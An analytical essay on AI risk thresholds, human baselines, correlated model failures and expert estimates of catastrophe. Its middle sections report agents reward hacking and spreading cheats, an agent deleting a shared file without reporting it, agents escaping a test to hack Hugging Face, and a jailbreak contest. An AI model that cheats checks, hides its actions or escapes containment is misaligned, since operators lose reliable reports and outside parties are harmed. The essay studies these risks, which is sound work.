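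Khlaaf and Myers West want limits for particular systems in particular uses, and regard talk of extinction as speculative. Their approach works well for a model that helps soldiers choose targets, because the whole weapon system has to meet a standard. Like HSE's remit, it is much less suited to cases where someone at home uses a chatbot to plan an attack.

### Why name a number?

A fixed limit on the total risk from all developers prevents the drift that can occur when companies compare each model with the last one. If the authority sets the limit before the analysis, as the Norwegian standard requires, motivated reasoning also becomes harder. A company that has already spent a billion dollars on a model has a strong incentive to decide that the model's risk is acceptable.

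A company can also use numbers to compare different dangers. It might unintentionally set capability thresholds that allow a one in 1,000 chance of a deadly cyberattack but only a one in 100,000 chance of an equally deadly biological attack. If it measured both risks in the same unit, the company could see that it should probably spend more on preventing the cyberattack.

A published number also lets the people at risk object to it. Many experts thought HSE's first figures for the risks of nuclear power were too uncertain and too difficult for the public. HSE published them anyway because it believed people should have an accurate account of major industrial risks.

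Governments often wait for a disaster before they set limits. Behrens and Özcan cite federally owned dams in the United States, which got their first safety guidelines in 1978, after several major failures, including that of the Teton Dam in 1976. Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate. Russell wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence before such a disaster happens.

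### Benefits and manipulation

Like MEM, a fixed limit can block a technology that would save far more lives than it endangers.

Defenders of a fixed limit can reply that regulators may consider benefits when they set it. Maritime regulators calculated how much economic benefit aviation produced for each death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work well for AI, because the method measures benefit by company revenue, which leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

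The Dutch flood advisers instead set the limit on individual risk according to how voluntary and beneficial an activity is. Their method accepts a yearly risk of one in 100 for mountaineers, but only one in a million for people living near a factory. By that reasoning, the limit on extinction risk should be strict, because nobody can opt out and many of the people at risk would gain little.

Another objection is that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If a model's estimated risk is twice the limit, changing a few uncertain assumptions may be much easier than making the model safer. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have a different assessor estimate each step of an attack, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step has less opportunity to steer the final estimate.

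But dividing the work this way can hide connections between the steps. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a tenth of all attackers succeed at each one. If success at one step is unrelated to success at the others, one attacker in 1,000 completes the attack. If the same skilled tenth succeeds at every step, one in ten does. Separate assessors could each correctly report 10% and the combined estimate could still be 100 times too low, so somebody independent has to look at the whole chain.

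Companies could also focus on meeting the limit and neglect cheap ways to make the system even safer. Knochenhauer and colleagues report this worry from the offshore industry. The usual remedy is to require companies to keep reducing risk under ALARP even when it is already below the limit. The Norwegian operators, for example, set an objective 100 times lower than their limit for large accidents.

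### What the estimates can do so far

The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. Experts can be badly wrong even about a device they designed themselves. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls that the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected its 1954 test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The unexpected fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

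A poor estimate may still be enough to show that a system exceeds a limit. Russell's multiples imply an extinction risk of one in 1,000 a year. If the true risk were 1,000 times lower, it would still be 100 times higher than the more lenient end of Russell's range. Showing that a system is below the limit is far harder, because the analyst has to rule out every important route to disaster, including ones nobody has thought of.

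Recent work has produced better methods, but few results that a regulator could compare with a limit. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that published scenarios tend to cover one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the path from hazard to harm. Most published estimates measure only what a model can do. Tegmark's 90% is a probability of the kind of event a limit would cover, but it applies to a hypothetical, highly advanced AI, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether to allow a model due for release next month.

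Touzet and colleagues propose that developers model the whole path, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They also found that nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarine operations all combine estimated probabilities with firm guarantees. For example, aviation has a rule that no single failure may foreseeably cause a catastrophe, and the rule applies whatever the calculated probability.

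AI developers can't yet offer an equivalent. They train models instead of specifying each part by hand, and can't predict everything a model will do from its design. Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe, so that protection against the worst outcomes would not depend on estimates alone.

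## When the AI fails differently from what it is compared with

Until someone can estimate the chance of a disaster well enough to check it against a fixed limit, most decisions about AI will rest on comparisons with people or existing systems. These are usually comparisons of failure rates, so a model passes if it makes mistakes no more often than the clerks it replaces. But two systems with the same failure rate may not be equally safe if one system's failures come all at once, escape notice or happen whenever an attacker wants them to.

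### A hundred errors a day

Suppose an AI system handles a million tasks a day, and each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong. The expected number of errors is 100 a day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is

√(1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 10,

so nearly every day has between 70 and 130 errors.

Now suppose the system makes no isolated mistakes, but on one day in 10,000 a shared fault breaks every task. Each task still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and the mean is still 100 a day, but the standard deviation is

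1,000,000 × √(0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 10,000.

This is an extreme case of correlated failure, in which many copies of a system fail at once from a shared cause. In general, for n tasks that each fail with probability p, the standard deviation of the number of failures is √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two tasks. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the tasks always fail together. Even a correlation of 0.0001 raises the standard deviation in this example from 10 to about 100.

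Whether the spread matters depends on the consequences of the errors. If each one is a lost parcel worth £10, the average cost is £1,000 a day in both cases, and a company that can absorb a £10 million loss has little reason to care about the difference. But suppose the errors can hurt people, and staff can correct up to 500 a day before they do. If the errors were independent, staff would practically never fall behind, but on the day of the shared fault, 999,500 errors would go uncorrected.

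Testing can easily miss a shared fault. The system with the shared fault has a 96% chance of making no errors in its first year. After such a year, a regulator who compared it with clerks who made 36,500 errors would conclude that it was far safer. If the year's 365 million tasks were independent, a perfect record would rule out an error rate above about 8 in a billion with 95% confidence, yet the true rate is 12,000 times higher. But the regulator has seen only 365 independent trials, one for each day, which rule out only a fault that strikes more often than about one day in 120.

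An advantage of shared faults is that a sudden collapse is easy to notice. If the tasks are spread evenly over the day and the operator stops the system within an hour, only about 42,000 of them fail, and one repair fixes every copy. But a subtle fault can go unnoticed. If an update made a medical model stop mentioning one dangerous drug interaction, its answers would look as good as before.

### How copies come to fail together

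People's errors are correlated too, for instance when a whole office works from the same wrong price list. But a thousand copies of a model are the same software, so they don't vary as a thousand clerks do in training, habits and attention. An unannounced update from the supplier, which Lee and colleagues warn about, can also reach every copy at once.

Bad behaviour can spread between agents that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used about 20,000 agents running on six frontier models. 33% of agents cheated when they knew that work passing the visible tests would count and had no earlier submissions to look at. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents,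 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Catching a cheat did little to prevent further cheating, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. An office worker who sees a colleague caught would normally take it as a warning. The percentages depend on how easy the tasks made cheating, but the differences are large enough to show that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will cheat alongside other agents.

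### Teams that are less safe than one agent

Agents that never cheat can still be less safe when they work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Either a single agent did the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

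With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, or 16 to 17 more missed among the 28 patients with sepsis in the test set. The team was less likely to run the finished program on real data, so it discovered the danger less often, and it was less likely to attempt a repair when it did. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams across the models tested. Each agent kept to its own part of the job and none was in charge of whether the whole program was safe, which Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility.

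Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

The size of the gap is hard to predict. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the same Mythos Preview team was only 3 points worse than the single agent. Both tasks came from earlier work that had already found such gaps, and all the models were Anthropic's, so 59 points is not typical of AI teams. Still, an operator who has tested one agent can't assume that a team of nine will be as safe.

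Diffusion of responsibility is also a familiar human failing, and Srinivasan and colleagues draw on research into the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The fair comparison for a team of agents is therefore a human team, which also has gaps between one person's job and the next.

### Good at hard tasks, unreliable at easy ones

Employers and licensing bodies test people on a small sample of tasks and infer from the results how well they would do the rest. Someone who can interpret a difficult scan can presumably also count the patients in the waiting room. This inference is much weaker for AI models.

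*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

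Part of that fall is arithmetic, because anyone who is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The test also uses only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks. It does show that models that can do advanced mathematics still make these mistakes. A comparison with professionals on hard cases would miss them, because it wouldn't include tasks as easy as counting mugs.

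### Failures that look like successes

When a person makes an honest mistake, the work usually fails its check. An agent that cheats passes the check, so its measured failure rate is too low. Suppose an agent visibly fails 20 of 1,000 tasks and cheats on another 80, while a person visibly fails 50 of the 1,000 and never cheats. The agent appears to fail less than half as often as the person, but it actually fails twice as often.

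In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

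The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI models cheated in its tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules expressly prohibited. All five models tested cheated at some point, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI used another AI model to detect cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds because that monitor can miss cases.

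Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Vaid's experiments give this some support. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But this is evidence about different tasks rather than higher stakes, and a model might be more careful when a mistake would obviously hurt someone.

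None of these tests measured how often people would cheat on the same tasks, so we can't tell whether 0.8% is better or worse than the human rate. The agents' rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, so "AI agents" is too broad a category to compare with humans.

### Attackers choose the failure

An ordinary failure rate is an average over the tasks a system happens to receive, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that make it fail. Gray Swan ran a contest from November 16 to 27, 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to bypass AI models' safeguards, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once.

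People and a model can have the same failure rate per attempt but pose very different dangers. Suppose any given trick fools 1% of clerks, and 1% of tricks fool a model. An attacker who tries about 100 tricks on the model can expect to find one that works, and can then use it on every copy, or publish it, until the developer fixes the fault. No trick works on every clerk, and a clerk who becomes suspicious can warn the others.

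Some agents have also become attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test escaped its limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated made contact with each other, and 700 of them took part in the attack. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of joining, only about 12 would have done so.

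A failure rate per task can't represent such an event, because the harm fell on a company outside the test and there is no sensible human baseline for how often people taking an exam work together to break into another organisation. In a 2026 letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah asked whether the rules for reporting such incidents were adequate.

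### What a sound human baseline needs

Where a human comparison does make sense, researchers often do it badly. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, who found that many human baselines use small samples or whoever is easy to recruit, give people and models different questions, and report no uncertainty. The 2026 paper names graduate students and the researchers' own collaborators as typical recruits.

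Recent studies also disagree about which human to use:

- *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI.
- *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task. Both could use an AI coding assistant, so the comparison was with people helped by AI.
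- *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in planning experiments, recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two attempted each task, with the same time and computing power as the AI, and the best attempt became the baseline.

A model could easily beat the first baseline and lose to the third. For safety, the right baseline is usually whoever would otherwise do the job, under the conditions they would face. For example, if a nurse at the end of a night shift would otherwise do it, a rested expert with a free afternoon is a poor comparison.

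*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, would let readers judge such choices. Developers would state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's.

Even a careful human baseline provides little information about rare errors, because human work is slow and expensive. A dozen volunteers can complete enough tasks to show roughly how often people succeed, but not enough to show how often they cause a disaster. To show with 95% confidence that people make a certain mistake less than once in 10,000 tasks, a researcher would need to observe about 30,000 tasks without that mistake. At five minutes each, those tasks would take 2,500 hours.

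### Doctors and models compared on harm

Medicine has one of the better comparisons. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 cases based on doctors' real requests for specialist advice. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated how much harm would come from taking or not taking each of thousands of possible actions. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

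Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an urgent test. Omissions make supervision harder, because a doctor reading a plausible answer can spot a dangerous drug more easily than a missing one.

The researchers then had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but still scored below frontier models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that the AI had given them. If they had added everything it suggested to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than the AI, so the physicians and the AI were making partly different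 mistakes.

This study has a relevant baseline, measures harm as well as accuracy, and separates harmful actions from harmful omissions. But it ranks physicians against models by a single score that combines both kinds of error, so a physician and a model with equal scores could endanger different patients. The automatic grader also tended to count anything implied but unstated as an omission, which may penalise physicians who write short notes. The cases were written requests about outpatients, so the results don't show how a model would do in an emergency ward.

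Wu and colleagues conclude that patient safety depends on a model's whole "failure profile", meaning the frequency, severity and type of its harmful errors. It is also useful to compare a model with doing nothing. A model that could cause severe harm in a quarter of cases might help a patient who has no access to a doctor, but endanger one who would otherwise see a good specialist.

### Models as powerful insiders

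Companies already entrust people with money, secrets and dangerous equipment without knowing exactly how often those people will fail. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026), the chief executive of Microsoft, proposes treating AI models the same way. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. A company should therefore give each model an identity and limited privileges, log its actions where the model can't alter the record, and let an authorised person stop it mid-task. These controls must sit outside the model. The company using the model remains responsible, whatever the supplier has promised.

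But access controls are only part of what restrains human insiders. A bank clerk who steals may go to prison, lose the job and never find another. The law can punish an agent's operator or developer, which gives them a reason to be careful, but the agent itself has no salary or liberty to lose. A bank can also dismiss one dishonest clerk and keep the other 999, but if one copy of a model steals, the bank has reason to distrust every copy, and withdrawing them all could stop the bank's work.

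People are also slow, which limits the damage they can do before someone notices. A company can impose the same limit on software. If an agent can approve 1,000 refunds an hour and a supervisor checks every two hours, a fault could produce 2,000 wrong refunds between checks. A cap of 50 an hour would reduce that to 100, but the company would lose much of the speed it bought the agent for.

Large human frauds usually need accomplices, any of whom may refuse or report the plan. If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 40%. If the ten are instead copies of one model that all behave alike, the chance is only 5%. A rule that two employees must approve every large payment therefore loses most of its value if copies of the same model give both approvals.

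Nadella argues that no important outcome should depend on one model, and no model should verify its own work. In the example with the shared fault, dividing the million tasks between two models with unrelated faults would make bad days twice as common but half as large, reducing the spread from 10,000 to about 7,000. Having the second model check the first would help much more, because a disaster would go undetected only if both failed on the same day. Wu and colleagues found that teams combining models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's model reviewed its own answers. This is some evidence that models from different companies make partly unrelated errors, though their faults are probably not fully independent.

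An AI insider has some advantages over a human one. A company can put the same model through thousands of staged temptations before giving it any access, record everything it does without invading anyone's privacy, and shut it down at once. But the company may not be able to tell from the logs why the model acted. Nadella wants models to reason in readable text but concedes that this text is not a reliable guide to what they are doing.

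The insider comparison is more useful for limiting losses than for deciding what loss is acceptable. A company that assumes the model is already compromised can work out the most it could steal or destroy with its access, without knowing how often the model fails. But access controls do little about harmful advice, because a chatbot can recommend the same wrong dose to a million people without any special access.

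### Comparing whole distributions of loss

Defenders of relative tests can accept everything above and reply that the tests have been comparing the wrong thing. Instead of average failure rates, a regulator could compare how often each system causes losses of every size. The new system would pass if, for every loss x,

P(new system's loss ≥ x) ≤ P(old system's loss ≥ x).

Suppose the clerks make independent errors, the AI has only the shared fault, and both average 100 errors a day:

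| Errors in one day | Clerks | AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | practically every day | 1 day in 10,000 |
| At least 100 | about half of all days | 1 day in 10,000 |
| At least 200 | practically never | 1 day in 10,000 |
| 1 million | practically never | 1 day in 10,000 |

The AI is better for small losses but worse for any loss above about 140 errors, so it fails the test. This improves on comparing averages, which would have shown no difference between the two. However, the test is very strict. An AI that eliminated nearly all errors but had a tiny chance of one bad day with a slightly larger loss would also fail. To approve that system, a regulator would have to decide how much worse a large loss is than many small ones, as when choosing the slope of an FN curve.

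The regulator could also compare each kind of failure separately. A hospital might make one comparison for missed diagnoses, another for harmful prescriptions and another for leaked records, and count the victims in each group of patients. That would show when harm falls on new victims, like the pedestrians in Koopman's objection to average crash rates. It would also stop a developer from offsetting a new danger against an unrelated improvement.

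Such a comparison needs data that hardly anyone has. The regulator first needs a list of possible failures, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list even the ways people could misuse their AI systems. For each failure, the regulator then needs the number of incidents, their severity and the amount of use. Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, of which 121 (3.4%) involved irreversible or critical harm, according to its page *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. But nobody has verified these reports, and nobody can turn them into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed in the same period. Users are also more likely to post about a deleted database than about a slightly wrong total. The regulator would need the same data for human workers, sorted into the same categories.

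To detect correlated failures, incident reports would also have to state which model and version was involved and when, so that investigators could trace a thousand separate complaints to one update. Srinivasan and colleagues usefully reported the worst tenth of runs as well as the average, but with about 30 runs for each arrangement, the worst tenth is only about three runs.

Operators cannot collect enough records in time to measure the risk of very rare shared faults. Showing with 95% confidence that such a fault occurs on fewer than one day in 10,000 would take about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one, and the supplier would have replaced the model long before then. Operators can still limit how many errors a shared fault causes, for example by giving each update to 1% of copies first. If they caught the fault at that stage, the bad day in the example would have 10,000 errors instead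 of a million.

The comparison also gives no usable limit for failures that the old system never had. If clerks have never joined hundreds of colleagues in hacking another company, their rate is effectively zero, and an AI with any chance of doing so fails the test. A regulator who is unwilling to ban the AI for this reason has to set a fixed limit on the acceptable chance.

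## Whether catastrophic risks can be compared at all

Setting a fixed limit on the chance of an unprecedented disaster is much easier than finding out whether a system meets it. Some people conclude that catastrophic risks cannot be compared with anything. They may mean that nobody can estimate the probability, that the possible loss is so large that it outweighs everything else, or that nobody could learn from the mistake afterwards. These problems are separate, so a comparison that fails because of one may not be affected by the others.

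### An estimate is only as good as its argument

Imagine a careful report that puts the chance of a new AI system killing everyone at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a report really estimates the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

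P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if it does. The second term is then

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million,

which is 100 times the risk stated in the report. Better calculations that lowered the stated risk to one in a trillion would change the total by only about 1%. With these figures, no single argument could show that the risk is below one in 10 million, so no company could use one to show that it met Russell's proposed limit on extinction, which is at least ten times stricter.

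A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated, but a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion. For a stated risk of 10%, the same flaw would lower the total only to 9.99%.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. A paper can also be wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

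Checking the arithmetic finds only some of these flaws. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, so a colleague could have checked every line and found nothing wrong.

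One flawed safety argument comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, critics worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. One analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

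The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case ignored survivorship bias, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The flaw turned out to be harmless, but the operators did not know that when they switched the collider on.

The formula's weak point is its estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that this is usually the hardest value to estimate. If it were one in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the possibility of a flaw would add only as much risk as the report had stated. Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* makes a related criticism of arguments that assign substantial probabilities to implausible claims without much new evidence. This is a fair warning against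 making up a high probability of catastrophe and multiplying it by the world's eight billion people. The warning applies less to AI than to strange matter because AI agents have already escaped a test and attacked another company, although that is still far from extinction.

AI risk analysts also lack the methods that make low estimates credible in other fields. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the way nuclear engineers model accidents works only if analysts can specify most failures in advance, which they can't do for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment. Researchers have described routes to catastrophe in increasing detail, but they have few ways to assign probabilities to them, and most of the numbers come from asking people for their estimates.

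### How far experts disagree

Estimates of the chance of doom from AI cover almost the whole range from zero to certainty. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports a 99.99% chance from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says that anyone who gives such an estimate is making a wild guess.

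Some people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many also don't say what period their estimate covers. A 20% chance within ten years is about 2% a year, but over 1,000 years it is about 0.02% a year.

A survey can fix the wording of a question about catastrophic risk, but the result still depends on who answers. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, and their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from a Harvard audience that answered nearly the same question before an event on the subject. The audience had chosen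 to attend, so its members were probably more worried than most people.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 about a more precise outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

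### What forecasting studies found

In 2022 the institute held a four-month tournament to see whether debate would bring such estimates together. The 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger says in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

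The forecasters' accuracy so far doesn't show whose estimates for 2100 to trust. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts had given it 8.6%. The experts were also less wrong about three other tests of AI. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals' accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk.

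A later project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A regulator could not simply average the two, because the result depends heavily on the method. The ordinary mean is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for numbers that differ by large multiples, is about 1.5%. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the groups' estimates were 40% and 30% when they considered the next 1,000 years and a broader set of bad outcomes.

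The way researchers ask the question may matter even more. Members of the public first put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. When researchers asked again after showing them the odds of some rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, the median answer fell to 1 in 30 million. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the first answer is about 1 in 4,000 a year, which is 25,000 times the more lenient end of Russell's range. The second is about 1 in 2 billion a year, which is below even the stricter end.

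Neither answer is necessarily what people believe. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, perhaps because they meant only "very unlikely". Experts may be less suggestible, but as of 2024 the researchers had not tried the experiment on them.

Even estimates this poor can show that AI exceeds a strict limit. The sceptical group's estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is about 1 in 60,000 a year. Even if only a tenth of that were the risk of extinction, it would be more than 100 times the lenient end of Russell's range. But both groups' estimates cover all AI over that period, not any single model.

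### When the worst case outweighs the rest

Even with perfect estimates of probability, the largest possible losses can dominate a comparison. How much they matter depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a technology causes an accident with at least one death once every 100 years on average. The table shows its expected deaths per year under three assumptions about the larger accidents:

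| Accidents with 100 times as many deaths are | Largest possible accident kills 1,000 | Kills 1 million | Kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times rarer | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 100 times rarer | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 10 times rarer | 0.6 | 20 | 1,800 |

The worst case hardly matters in the first row, but in the last row the catastrophic tail contains nearly all the expected deaths, so the answer depends on how large an accident the analyst considers possible. Statisticians call a tail "fat" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls as slowly as it does there.

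Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that limited data makes tails fat, because analysts have to estimate the spread of outcomes as well as the average and could be wrong about either. For a quantity that follows a bell curve with a known average and spread, the chance of a value more than ten standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 10²³. If the average is known but the analyst has to estimate the spread from four observations, the chance of a value more than ten estimated standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3,600.

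More observations make extreme values less likely, but with any finite number of observations, the distribution's tail stays fatter than a bell curve's. If the harm grows fast enough towards the extreme, and nobody can put a firm upper limit on it, the expected loss has no finite value. This is Weitzman's "dismal theorem". Cost-benefit analysis then gives no answer, or gives one that depends on the upper limit the analyst picks.

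Another climate economist, Nordhaus (2010), objects that the theorem holds only under limited conditions about the structure of uncertainty and society's aversion to risk. If the tail is thinner, or if the weight given to extra losses rises less steeply near the extreme, the expected loss is finite and ordinary analysis works. For AI, the upper limit on losses depends on whether future generations count. AI cannot kill more people than are alive, but including the generations that extinction would prevent requires a much higher limit, and there is no agreement on how much higher.

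Nordhaus's objection works against an infinite expected loss but less well against the practical problem. The last row of the table shows that this problem arises even when the expected loss is finite. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. We don't know whether losses from AI have a fat tail, but they plausibly do, because a single fault can affect every copy of a model at once.

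### ALARP when everyone is at stake

Feakins and colleagues' suggestion that ALARP eases the problem of unbounded severity needs a finite value for the loss. The obvious one is HSE's figure for preventing a death, multiplied by everyone alive:

8 billion × £2,264,000 ≈ £18,000 trillion.

With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to buy any £1 million safety measure that lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 180 billion. For a £10 billion measure, the threshold would be about 1 in 18 million. The burden of proof is on the developer, and no developer could prove that a sensible measure would reduce the risk by less than the threshold. ALARP would therefore require practically every measure that might help, including not building the model.

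Under this calculation, a developer would also have to spend up to £1,800 trillion to reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point. That is absurd, because it is many times what the world produces in a year. HSE's figure is a value for small changes in many people's risk, and there is no reason to expect it to hold when the whole economy could also be lost.

A developer could avoid these demands by treating any probability below some cut-off as zero, because ALARP would then not require any measures to reduce risks below it. With a cut-off of one in a million, the developer could refuse to spend £1 million on removing a nine in 10 million chance of extinction, even though by the same arithmetic that measure is worth £16 billion before any disproportion factor.

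If the loss were infinite, ALARP would not favour caution. Releasing a model might cause extinction, but withholding it might leave humanity without help against a deadly pandemic. Both choices would have an infinite expected loss, so ALARP could not rank them. Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry, that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil in case it ended the world. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the risks cancel. With AI, releasing and withholding a model could each plausibly lead to catastrophe, and there is no reason to think the risks are equal, so somebody has to estimate the difference.

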